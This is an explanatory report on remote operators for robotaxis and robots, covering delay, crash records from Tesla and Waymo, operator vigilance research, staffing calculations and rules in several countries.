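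Typical figures also don't show how long the slow messages take. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and May Mobility's worst case is about four times its usual delay. Messages may be slower when a crowd blocks a street, because the crowd can also overload the mobile network there. The companies may also have measured delay between different points. A complete figure for remote driving would include the time from light reaching the camera to the image appearing on the operator's screen, and the time from the operator's movement to the vehicle's response.

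Tesla gave no figure for delay, although it is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive the vehicles remotely. Markey's office notes that no federal standard or research has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous, so each company has in effect set its own limit.

### How far the vehicle travels before it brakes

Suppose a child steps out in front of a car under remote control. The image has to reach the operator, the operator has to react, and the brake command has to get back to the car. During all this, the car covers a distance of

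d = v × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where v is its speed, t₁ the delay from car to operator, t₂ the reaction time and t₃ the delay from operator to car.

At 10 miles per hour (4.47 metres per second), the car travels 4.47 × 1.5 = 6.7 metres before the brakes engage if the link takes 250 milliseconds each way and the operator takes one second to react. Firm braking adds about 2 metres. A driver in the car with the same reaction time would start braking after 4.5 metres, so the link delay adds 2.2 metres. With a delay of 500 milliseconds each way, the car travels 8.9 metres before braking.

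One second is an optimistic reaction time for someone who has just connected to an unfamiliar street. At 2 miles per hour, the speed used with Waymo's tool, the car would travel 1.3 metres before braking. At 35 miles per hour, an ordinary limit for a main road in a US city, it would travel 23.5 metres. Limiting the speed is much more effective than improving the network, because at 10 miles per hour halving the network delay shortens the distance by about a metre, while halving the speed shortens it by more than three.

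### Five crashes with a Tesla operator driving

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA. Tesla has reported five in which a remote operator was driving. The first two could be identified only when Tesla removed the redactions from its crash descriptions in May 2026, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* covers the third, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) covers two more from August.

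| Date and place | Situation | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board requested support | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor requested help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car needed help to leave a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
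| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was passing between a utility pole and a dumpster in an alley | The dumpster | about 1 mph |

The first crash caused a minor injury, and the others damaged only property. None of the reports from July 2025 or August 2026 involved a passenger. In late November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) still counted five such crashes in NHTSA's latest data, out of 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported since July 2025.

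Tesla's crash reports can't show how often remote takeovers end in a collision, because takeovers without a collision don't produce crash reports. Lambert's observation that every takeover in the reports ended in a collision would therefore be true however good the operators were. Judging their record would require the total number of takeovers, which Tesla doesn't publish. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but might be a good record in 50,000. Operators also receive the cases that the software couldn't handle, so they would probably hit things more often than the software even if they drove just as well.

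Motorhead also notes that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote operator driving at the time. This is expected, because the companies' remote staff don't drive the cars. The reports don't show that advice is safer than remote driving, because bad advice can also lead to a crash, and a car that nobody can move may block an ambulance.

In the descriptions, all five cars hit objects that weren't moving, so slow reactions to a sudden hazard are an unlikely explanation. The operators more probably misjudged where the car was or how much room it had. Delay can contribute even at very low speed. With the 1.5 seconds assumed above, a car at 0.4 miles per hour moves 27 centimetres before the operator can correct it, which may be more than the gap beside a concrete mixer. When the car is in a tight space, the operator should move it a little, stop, and wait for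 the video to catch up before moving again.

Tesla's letter doesn't list automatic braking for obstacles among the limits on remote driving. If the car has such a function, it didn't prevent these collisions. A tree stump in long grass is hard for any system to detect, but a fence and a barricade should be easier. Letting the automated system still stop the car while a person steers would be sensible, provided the operator can override a false detection at walking pace.

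A lower speed limit would also have helped in the two fastest crashes. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so at 2 miles per hour those collisions would have had about 5 or 6 percent of the energy. But moving a car 20 metres takes about 22 seconds at 2 miles per hour and less than 5 at 10, which could matter if the car has stopped on a railway crossing. A company could set 2 miles per hour as the normal limit and require a supervisor's approval for anything higher.

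Such cases are hard to find because of how Tesla classified the crashes. Tesla did not mark the driver field as remote in the first two reports, and according to Motorhead, it reported the automated system as engaged in all five. A researcher who relied on the coded fields alone would find only three of the five remote-driving crashes and might attribute all five to the software.

### The school bus in Austin

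A remote operator can cause a dangerous manoeuvre without touching the controls. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then made a dangerous manoeuvre after a remote operator answered its query.

The bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. The Waymo, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

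After the Waymo sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. The agent in Michigan then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. The NTSB reports that six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and that nobody was hurt.

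The NTSB is still investigating why the agent gave the wrong answer. Markey's office suggested that a slow connection may have delivered outdated information. An ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds could hardly explain the error, because the car had already stopped for the bus and several vehicles had gone by before the agent answered. A still image from before the signals came on could explain it, as could a small or badly angled view of the bus or a hurried glance. Four passing cars may also have made stopping seem unnecessary.

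The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, which can't have helped. "No" could mean that the agent saw a different kind of bus or a school bus with its lights off. Separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option, would have made a mistake easier to notice.

This was a different fault from the one Waymo had tried to fix two months earlier. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the earlier fault came from an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on to clear the way, because the software had wrongly classed them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this behaviour. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17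 November 2025.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, and asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The wrong answer in January came after that. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also examining a case from 25 March 2026.

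On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Austin's schools have documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six, and most of the incidents under review happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

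According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. That is somewhat encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The totals from Austin and Atlanta also don't show how often a remote operator's answer contributed. This matters for the remedy, because software that makes a car wait for every school bus it recognises won't help if the car can still proceed when a remote operator wrongly says the signals are off.

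### An answer that contradicts the sensors

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt that. The assurance is probably sound for one kind of advice but weak for another.

If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can check the suggestion against its own measurements and refuse it. The car can't check an answer about what something means in the same way, because it asked only after its own software couldn't settle the question. The lane past the bus may well have been clear. Waymo similarly noted in its recall report on the earlier incidents that its cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while driving past a bus. But the law requires drivers to wait because a child may run out from behind the bus, where no sensor can detect them.

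Should a robot then accept an answer that its own sensors contradict? A calculation helps here. Suppose the car's software puts the probability that the signals are active at p. The agent wrongly answers "No" with probability m when they are active, and correctly answers "No" with probability c when they are not. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active after all is

(p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × c)

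With p = 0.7, m = 0.02 and c = 0.98, this comes to 4.5 percent. Although the agent is right 98 times out of 100, about one "No" in 22 would send the car past an active bus.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake is. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when the probability that the bus is active is below about 0.1 percent. One "No" leaves the probability well above that limit. A second "No" from another agent would bring it just under the limit if the two agents' errors were independent, but two people looking at the same poor picture will often make the same mistake.

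The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. A robot should accept without further checks any answer that makes it more cautious. At worst, a "Yes" in Austin would have made the car wait briefly. The robot should require stronger evidence before accepting an answer that makes it less cautious, especially when its own sensors contradict that answer.

Companies employ remote staff because the software is sometimes wrong, so remote help is useless if the robot rejects every answer that contradicts its own assessment. It might wait indefinitely for a bus that has broken down with its lights on, or refuse to drive through harmless steam. A contradiction should therefore lead to another step rather than a permanent refusal. The car could send the question to a more senior agent with a live view, or wait until the bus moves or pulls in its stop arms. Waymo already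 has a senior team in the United States for complex events, though its letter doesn't list conflicts between a car's assessment and an agent's answer as a reason to involve that team.

Other robots can often check an operator's answer directly. If a warehouse arm asks whether its gripper is empty and the operator answers "yes", but the force sensor in the wrist registers two kilograms, the arm should keep the gripper closed and report the discrepancy. The operator may be looking at a box that hides the one in the gripper. If the sensor is faulty, a technician should find the fault before the arm moves over anyone's head.

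### Operating a humanoid from a distance

The operator and the robot usually share control when a humanoid is teleoperated. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves handheld controllers, and the robot's arms and hands copy the movements. The robot's balance controller keeps it upright, because no one could do that through a delayed video link. If the link fails, the robot has to stay standing, stop its arms and, in most cases, keep hold of whatever it is carrying.

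The humanoid maker 1X opened orders for NEO, a household robot, in October 2025. Owners could book a 1X employee to operate the robot remotely for chores it couldn't yet do by itself. The company said owners would have to approve each session, could put parts of the home off limits, and could have the software blur people in the operator's view. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot that month, a person was operating it throughout, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes.

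These conditions mostly protect privacy, which is a bigger problem in a home than on a street. Motional can limit its agents to cameras that face outwards, but an operator unloading a dishwasher remotely has to see the kitchen. Physical safety needs separate limits, such as a cap on the force and speed of the arms and a ban on carrying boiling water. An operator who can't feel how hard the robot's hand is pressing, and sees the result a quarter of a second late, shouldn't be able to exceed those limits by mistake.

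People already routinely take over from robots in shops. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that workers in Manila were helping robots made by Telexistence stock shelves in Japanese convenience stores. The robots, which are not walking humanoids, placed drinks on the shelves by themselves, and a worker took control when a robot dropped or misplaced an item. The task suits remote work because the robot can stand still while it waits for help and a dropped drink rarely hurts anyone.

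Outsiders often can't tell who is controlling a humanoid. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, and the extent of remote operation became clear only afterwards. A demonstration like that is weak evidence of what the learned policy can do. It can also create a safety risk, because a person standing next to a robot may assume it has detected them when that depends on what an operator can see through a headset. A light or a spoken notice on the robot would be an inexpensive way to show that an operator is in control.

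Crash reports revealed Tesla's five remote-driving collisions, but makers of household robots publish nothing comparable.

### Rules for remote operators

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey's office urged policymakers to set clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. NHTSA can set conditions in individual cases. Zoox needed an NHTSA exemption for its vehicles, and the exemption permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

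California goes further. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has training requirements for remote operators, which Zoox wrote that it follows. The DMV also reviews Nuro's California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Since July 2026, state law AB 1777 has required driverless vehicles to have a two-way voice link so that police officers or firefighters beside a car can speak to a remote operator. When the operator's view is poor, an officer at the scene can describe what the cameras miss.

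Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, licensed operators will be responsible for journeys in which nobody on board is in charge of the vehicle. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Remote driving raises a separate problem when the driver is in another country, because British police can't stop or test them there. The Law Commission of England and Wales therefore recommended in 2023 that the government prohibit remote driving from abroad.

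China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully driverless taxis to run with remote safety operators instead of staff on board, but only if the city government agrees and the taxis stay in designated areas. Each operator may be responsible for no more than three taxis.

Germany has the most detailed rules for handling bad advice from a remote operator. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch it off or approve a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must go to a minimal risk condition by itself. A separate ordinance covers remote driving and took effect in December 2025 as a five-year trial.

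Even the German rule might not have kept the Waymo in Austin from moving, because the rule depends on the vehicle detecting the danger. A car with a clear lane ahead and a wrong answer about the bus may not detect any.

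## Keeping operators attentive and having enough of them

A person has to notice any hazard that a robot cannot detect itself, and must be free to respond. Operators tend to become inattentive when they have too little to do, and an overloaded team cannot answer robots' requests promptly.

### What happens to attention over a watch

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when they tested radar operators who had to notice infrequent signals. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline in performance on such tasks happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and signals are rare, as in supervising a reliable robot.

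Rice University (2019) describes an experiment in which people supervised a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes. Sixty drivers took part, according to Electronics360. They had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at intersections from those that stuck out dangerously into the car's lane, a hazard it could not detect. Their accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over the drive. Even in the first ten minutes, before boredom had much time to set in, accuracy was at best close to 88 percent, or about one wrong judgement in eight.

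Another 40-minute simulator experiment, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, also found that people detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. They rated monitoring as demanding and stressful, so an operator who appears to be doing nothing may be getting tired.

*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared driving a car with supervising a self-driving one in the same people. Each of the 59 participants completed two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, in random order. In one they drove, and in the other they kept their hands on the wheel while the car drove itself. Electrodes recorded slow rolling eye movements, a sign that someone is falling asleep. After each drive, participants took a five-minute reaction test, which counted responses slower than half a second as lapses.

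| Group | Slow eye movements, watching / driving | Effect size | Lapses, watching / driving | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (19 people) | 14.5 / 5.0 | 0.79 | 2.3 / 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Repeat (20 people) | 6.9 / 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 0.43 |
| With music (20 people) | 5.8 / 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.5 / 0.8 | No significant difference |

The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Watching made people sleepier in all three groups, so the evidence for that effect is strong. The evidence on lapses is weaker because the original group's figures come from only nine people.

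Average reaction times slowed by 16 to 22 milliseconds in the two groups without music. A car at 45 miles per hour travels less than half a metre in that time, so occasional long lapses matter far more than the average slowdown. Music seemed to prevent the extra lapses, but the people who heard it were a separate group, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Nobody had to take over the car, so the study shows how sleepy supervisors become but not how many hazards they would miss.

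A remote assistant has a different job, since the robot sends a request when it needs help. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) had participants resolve routine requests from automated vehicles at a prototype workstation, with and without a secondary task. The secondary task did not affect how quickly they reacted to a notification, but it made them take longer to complete the request, apparently because they needed extra time to work out what was going on. A company that measures only how fast its agents pick up a request would miss this delay.

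### From the simulator to real work

Results from real vehicles are mostly similar, though the samples are small. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) followed seven safety drivers, people who sit in an automated vehicle to take over if necessary. All seven paid regular attention on the first lap. Only two did so on every lap, four fluctuated between regular and low attention, and one dropped to low attention and stayed there. Flynn-Evans and colleagues also cite a test-track study in which people became sleepier over a 45-minute drive in a partly automated car.

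Level 2 cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to keep watching. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, a study on real roads, found that whether automation was associated with fatigue depended on what it was compared with. Against a strong control condition, the effect was smaller than some earlier research suggested. A driver who dozes off while using automation might also have dozed off in an ordinary car.

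Simulators probably exaggerate some problems and understate others. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may care less than they would on a road. But an experiment has to include enough hazards to measure how people respond, while a supervisor of a good robot may not see one for days. Simulators are closer to the real job for remote operators in one respect, because remote operators also sit in front of screens and don't feel the vehicle move.

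These experiments therefore apply best to people who watch continuously, such as safety drivers and others who must decide when to take over from a robot. They are weaker evidence about assistants who answer a short question every few minutes. For them, the slower understanding found in the workstation experiment is probably more relevant.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat as the human backup and had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. The timing below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

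| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's system detects the pedestrian, about 107 metres ahead |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver's normal scan of the road would include the pedestrian |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent but holds back its brakes |
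| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to a false alarm and to give the operator time to take over. Even an attentive operator could not have stopped the car in the time left. After the one-second delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash.

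An attentive operator would have had to act earlier, without help from the system. The NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The actual operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

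The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. A camera in the car faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, who then had to both watch the road and log events on a tablet. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving because its radar might interfere with the test system. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

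Visual Expert, a site on human factors, finds it surprising that the NTSB accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, yet listed the operator's failure as the cause and the company's decisions only as contributing factors. The criticism has some merit. Streaming a show was a deliberate breach of the rules, not just a lapse of attention, but a supervisor who watched a few minutes of her recordings would probably have noticed it. If the company had only replaced her, the next operator would also have worked alone, with a camera whose recordings nobody checked.

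The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails, so more reliable automation can make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, however, 16 people supervised automation of varying reliability, and their minds wandered about as much whether it was reliable or not. This suggests that a less reliable system wouldn't necessarily keep its supervisor attentive, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

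### How many robots one person can handle

Putting one person in every vehicle is expensive, so companies want each operator to support as many robots as possible. Researchers call this number fan-out and estimate it as

fan-out = (time a robot runs unaided + time it needs the person) / time it needs the person

The monitor from the earlier warehouse example called an operator 67 times during 1,000 two-minute tasks, or about once every 30 minutes of robot work. If each call takes a minute, fan-out is (30 + 1) / 1 = 31 robots.

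Both times can change fan-out a great deal. The operator could support 61 robots if they ran for an hour between calls, or only 16 if each call took two minutes. The design of the operator's controls is therefore important. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways of guiding automated vehicles past road works: planning a path, setting waypoints and guiding the trajectory. It treats a related measure, "neglected time", as the most important measure of efficiency when requests arrive in parallel.

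The formula gives an upper limit. An operator with 31 robots would be busy every minute of the shift, and any two calls at the same time would make one robot wait. For a large fleet whose calls arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait for a single operator:

average wait = average call length × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time that the operator is busy. With one-minute calls, a robot waits one minute on average when the operator is busy half the time, four minutes at 80 percent and 19 minutes at 95 percent. The last bit of efficiency is therefore extremely costly in waiting time.

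A company can avoid most of this waiting by pooling its operators. Suppose 70 operators share one queue of 30-second calls, and each is busy 80 percent of the time. The average wait is about a tenth of a second, compared with two minutes for an equally busy operator working alone. In a large pool, someone is nearly always free, even when several calls arrive at once.

Pooling works only if the robots need help independently of each other. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update can make hundreds of robots call for help at once. The average number of calls per hour over the past year is of very little use for predicting how many will come in on such a day.

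Using operators fully also conflicts with keeping them ready. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that remote drivers wait for a vehicle to call, and one said that the work is profitable only if operators use the waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. The workstation experiment suggests that operators respond more slowly if they have to continue a second task during a call. A reasonable compromise is to give them tasks they can drop as soon as a call comes in.

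### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo is one of the few companies whose figures allow a rough calculation of vehicles per remote agent. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, it reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent.

The letter doesn't give the time an agent spends on each request, only the average time from a request to an answer, which is "a matter of seconds". If each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, the 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. That is enough for 3,000 vehicles if each sends a request no more than once every 21 minutes. The actual request rate is unknown. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that none of the seven companies Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

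Now suppose an event causes every vehicle to send one request within five minutes. The agents answer 700 requests in that time, leaving 2,300 that take about 16 more minutes to clear. The average wait is about eight minutes. The table shows how much these results depend on the assumed handling time.

| Time per request (assumed) | Requests answered per minute | Still waiting after 5 minutes | Further time to clear |
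|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 280 | 1,600 | 6 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 140 | 2,300 | 16 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 2,650 | 38 minutes |

The example is harsher than reality in some ways. Waymo's vehicles are spread over several cities, some are parked or charging, and the cars' software resolves most requests before an agent answers. But the example is too lenient in assuming that every agent may answer every request, since Waymo certifies agents for particular types of request. It also assumes that each car sends only one request, whereas a car in a blacked-out district may need help again at the next junction.

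### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may ask a remote agent to confirm that it can go and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

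Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up parking or recalling the cars.

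Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car, by the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

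These numbers don't fit the simple calculation well. If all 829 vehicles had each sent one request within the same five minutes, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request would have fallen only 129 requests behind and caught up in less than a minute. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required an answer, the agents would have received an average of at most about 20 requests a minute between noon and the suspension, a seventh of their assumed capacity.

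Either the requests came in a very sharp peak, or the team could handle far fewer than 140 a minute. Agents may have needed more than 30 seconds per answer because a dark, crowded junction is hard to judge on a screen, many may have been busy with other cities, or fewer may have been on duty than in February. Waymo has not published the figures that would settle this. The county transport agency SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles at a city hearing in March 2026.

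The consequences were more serious than Waymo indicated in its filing. The company wrote that it could not speculate about emergency crews' experience and mentioned two cars that crews had moved by hand. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

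The same event also overloaded the telephone line that Waymo provides for emergency services, so the city had trouble reporting blocked cars while the cars had trouble reaching a person. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the line 31 times and, in one case, spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, called this an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). This is mostly right, because the cars sent their requests and waited as Waymo had intended. But Waymo had also chosen to let hundreds of cars send staff the same request. It wrote that the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment, and a rule that works for 50 cars can overwhelm the staff when there are 800.

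Answering requests in the order they arrive may not clear such a jam. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. An agent who sees only one car's request can't easily tell that the car is blocking five others.

### Shifts and breaks

Most companies try to keep remote staff attentive by limiting their hours. The letters to Markey describe quite different practices.

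| Company | Typical shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, for 3 or 4 days in a row | Lunch and further breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | About 7 hours of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, for at most 5 days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
| Waymo | About 9 hours, including nights | Agents can log out when tired |

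None of the letters compares error rates early and late in a shift, so they offer no evidence about which practice works best. A twelve-hour night shift seems long for work that depends on judgement. Sleep before the shift matters too. In one of the three groups that Flynn-Evans and colleagues tested, people who usually slept less showed more signs of falling asleep while supervising, and participants averaged only about six hours a night. May Mobility has its agents confirm before each shift that they are well rested, but agents who need the day's pay have a reason to say yes even when they are tired.

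A limit on hours does little to prevent the drop in attention that comes in the first 15 minutes. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, but that crash happened 19 minutes into the drive. For people who watch continuously, frequent rotation between watching and other work looks more promising than a shorter day. Uber also went back to two operators per car, so that the one in the driver's seat could concentrate on the road with a colleague beside them. The NTSB considered this a step in the right direction but did not measure its effect.

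### Planted test events

A company can also check operators' attention directly by planting test events. Railways have long used a simple version, in which drivers have to hold down a pedal or press a button at intervals to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), early experiments and field studies showed that drivers learn to respond automatically, even when their vigilance and awareness of the situation are poor. A button that remote operators press to confirm they are still there would probably have the same weakness.

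A better test would require the same judgement as the real work. The software could occasionally send an agent a recorded scene with a known answer, such as a school bus with its lights flashing, and check the agent's response against it. That response must never reach a real car. These tests would make important events less rare, which the vigilance research suggests should help agents stay attentive, although they might learn to recognise the recordings.

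Planted scenes would be useful even if they didn't improve attention, because they measure how often people are wrong. If a team answers 300 of them without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such scenes is below 1 percent. At one test per agent per hour, 70 agents would finish in a little over four hours, using less than 1 percent of their assumed capacity. A single agent would need 300 hours, so the method works much better for checking a team than an individual.

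In their letters, Tesla says it audits a random selection of past help requests, and Waymo says it uses recordings of real events in its training simulations and samples agents' work for quality checks. Audits can find mistakes only if the auditor knows the right answer, and they don't make rare events more frequent for the person on duty.

### Better alerts

After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that detects when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds. It alerts the operator at once and sends a report to a supervisor. It would very likely have caught an operator who was watching a show on her phone. It is less useful for catching an operator who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

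In the workstation experiment, a secondary task didn't delay remote assistants' reaction to a notification. They spent the time resolving the request, so a louder or brighter alert probably wouldn't have saved much. An alert should therefore help the assistant understand the scene, for example with a clip of the last ten seconds, the robot's planned path and the exact point of uncertainty. This is an inference from one experiment, but a company could easily test it by timing its assistants with and without the clip.

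Supervisors need alerts about the whole fleet as well. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after requests surged. If requests exceed capacity by ten a minute, 550 are waiting after 55 minutes. Waymo has since added an alert that tells staff when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, so that they can respond earlier.

### Reserve staff

At the end of the city hearing on the power cut, San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood said that Waymo needed to expand its staff and be able to draw on a much larger workforce in emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In the staffing example, however, keeping up with 3,000 requests in five minutes would take 300 agents, more than four times as many as Waymo has on duty. A company is unlikely to keep the extra 230 people on standby for a surge that comes once a year.

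A company could instead have staff from other departments on call, but they would need training and regular practice. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Remote driving takes particularly long to learn. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) studied remote drivers with a safety driver on board, and found that the first 200 kilometres of experience were crucial. Newer remote drivers braked late at stop signs and accelerated too harshly, and the safety driver had to step in significantly less often as the remote drivers gained experience. A reserve operator who last practised a year ago may well make beginners' mistakes when called in on the most difficult days.

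Reducing the number of robots that need help is usually quicker than adding operators. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are, and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer sessions to another centre. A warehouse could likewise pause half its robots when the queue for help grows too long. This lowers output, but it works within minutes and requires no extra training. The reduction has to begin early, because a robotaxi already stuck at a junction can't be withdrawn from service without help.

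### Robots that can wait safely

How many operators a fleet needs depends on how long each robot can wait. In the staffing example, the last vehicle waits about 16 minutes for an answer, which is annoying if it is in a parking space but could be disastrous if it is blocking a fire engine.

Aurora requires that a truck stay safe even if no remote specialist ever answers its request. The truck would then pull off the freeway or make another safe manoeuvre by itself. This is the right requirement, although Aurora's letter contains no test results showing how reliably the trucks meet it. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection. In San Francisco, however, the problem was a slow answer, and some cars stood at the intersection waiting for one. This probably didn't put the cars at risk of a collision, but it made the street unsafe for people who needed an ambulance.

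A robot should therefore look for a suitable waiting place before it asks an operator for help, or move to one after a fixed time without an answer. A car could ask about a traffic light that is out while approaching it, and pull in at the kerb if it gets no reply. A warehouse robot could leave the aisle. A humanoid carrying a box should put it down and sit or crouch, so that it doesn't have to keep its balance while it waits.

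Robots can also request help less often. Waymo can now inform cars that they are in a region with a power cut. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), these cars no longer need to contact an agent when they meet dark signals. This removes the cause of the backlog, but it also removes a human check that Waymo introduced out of caution. The 7,000 crossings in December are some evidence that the cars can handle dark signals alone, but Waymo has not said how many involved an agent's confirmation, so outsiders can't tell how well the cars would have done without help.

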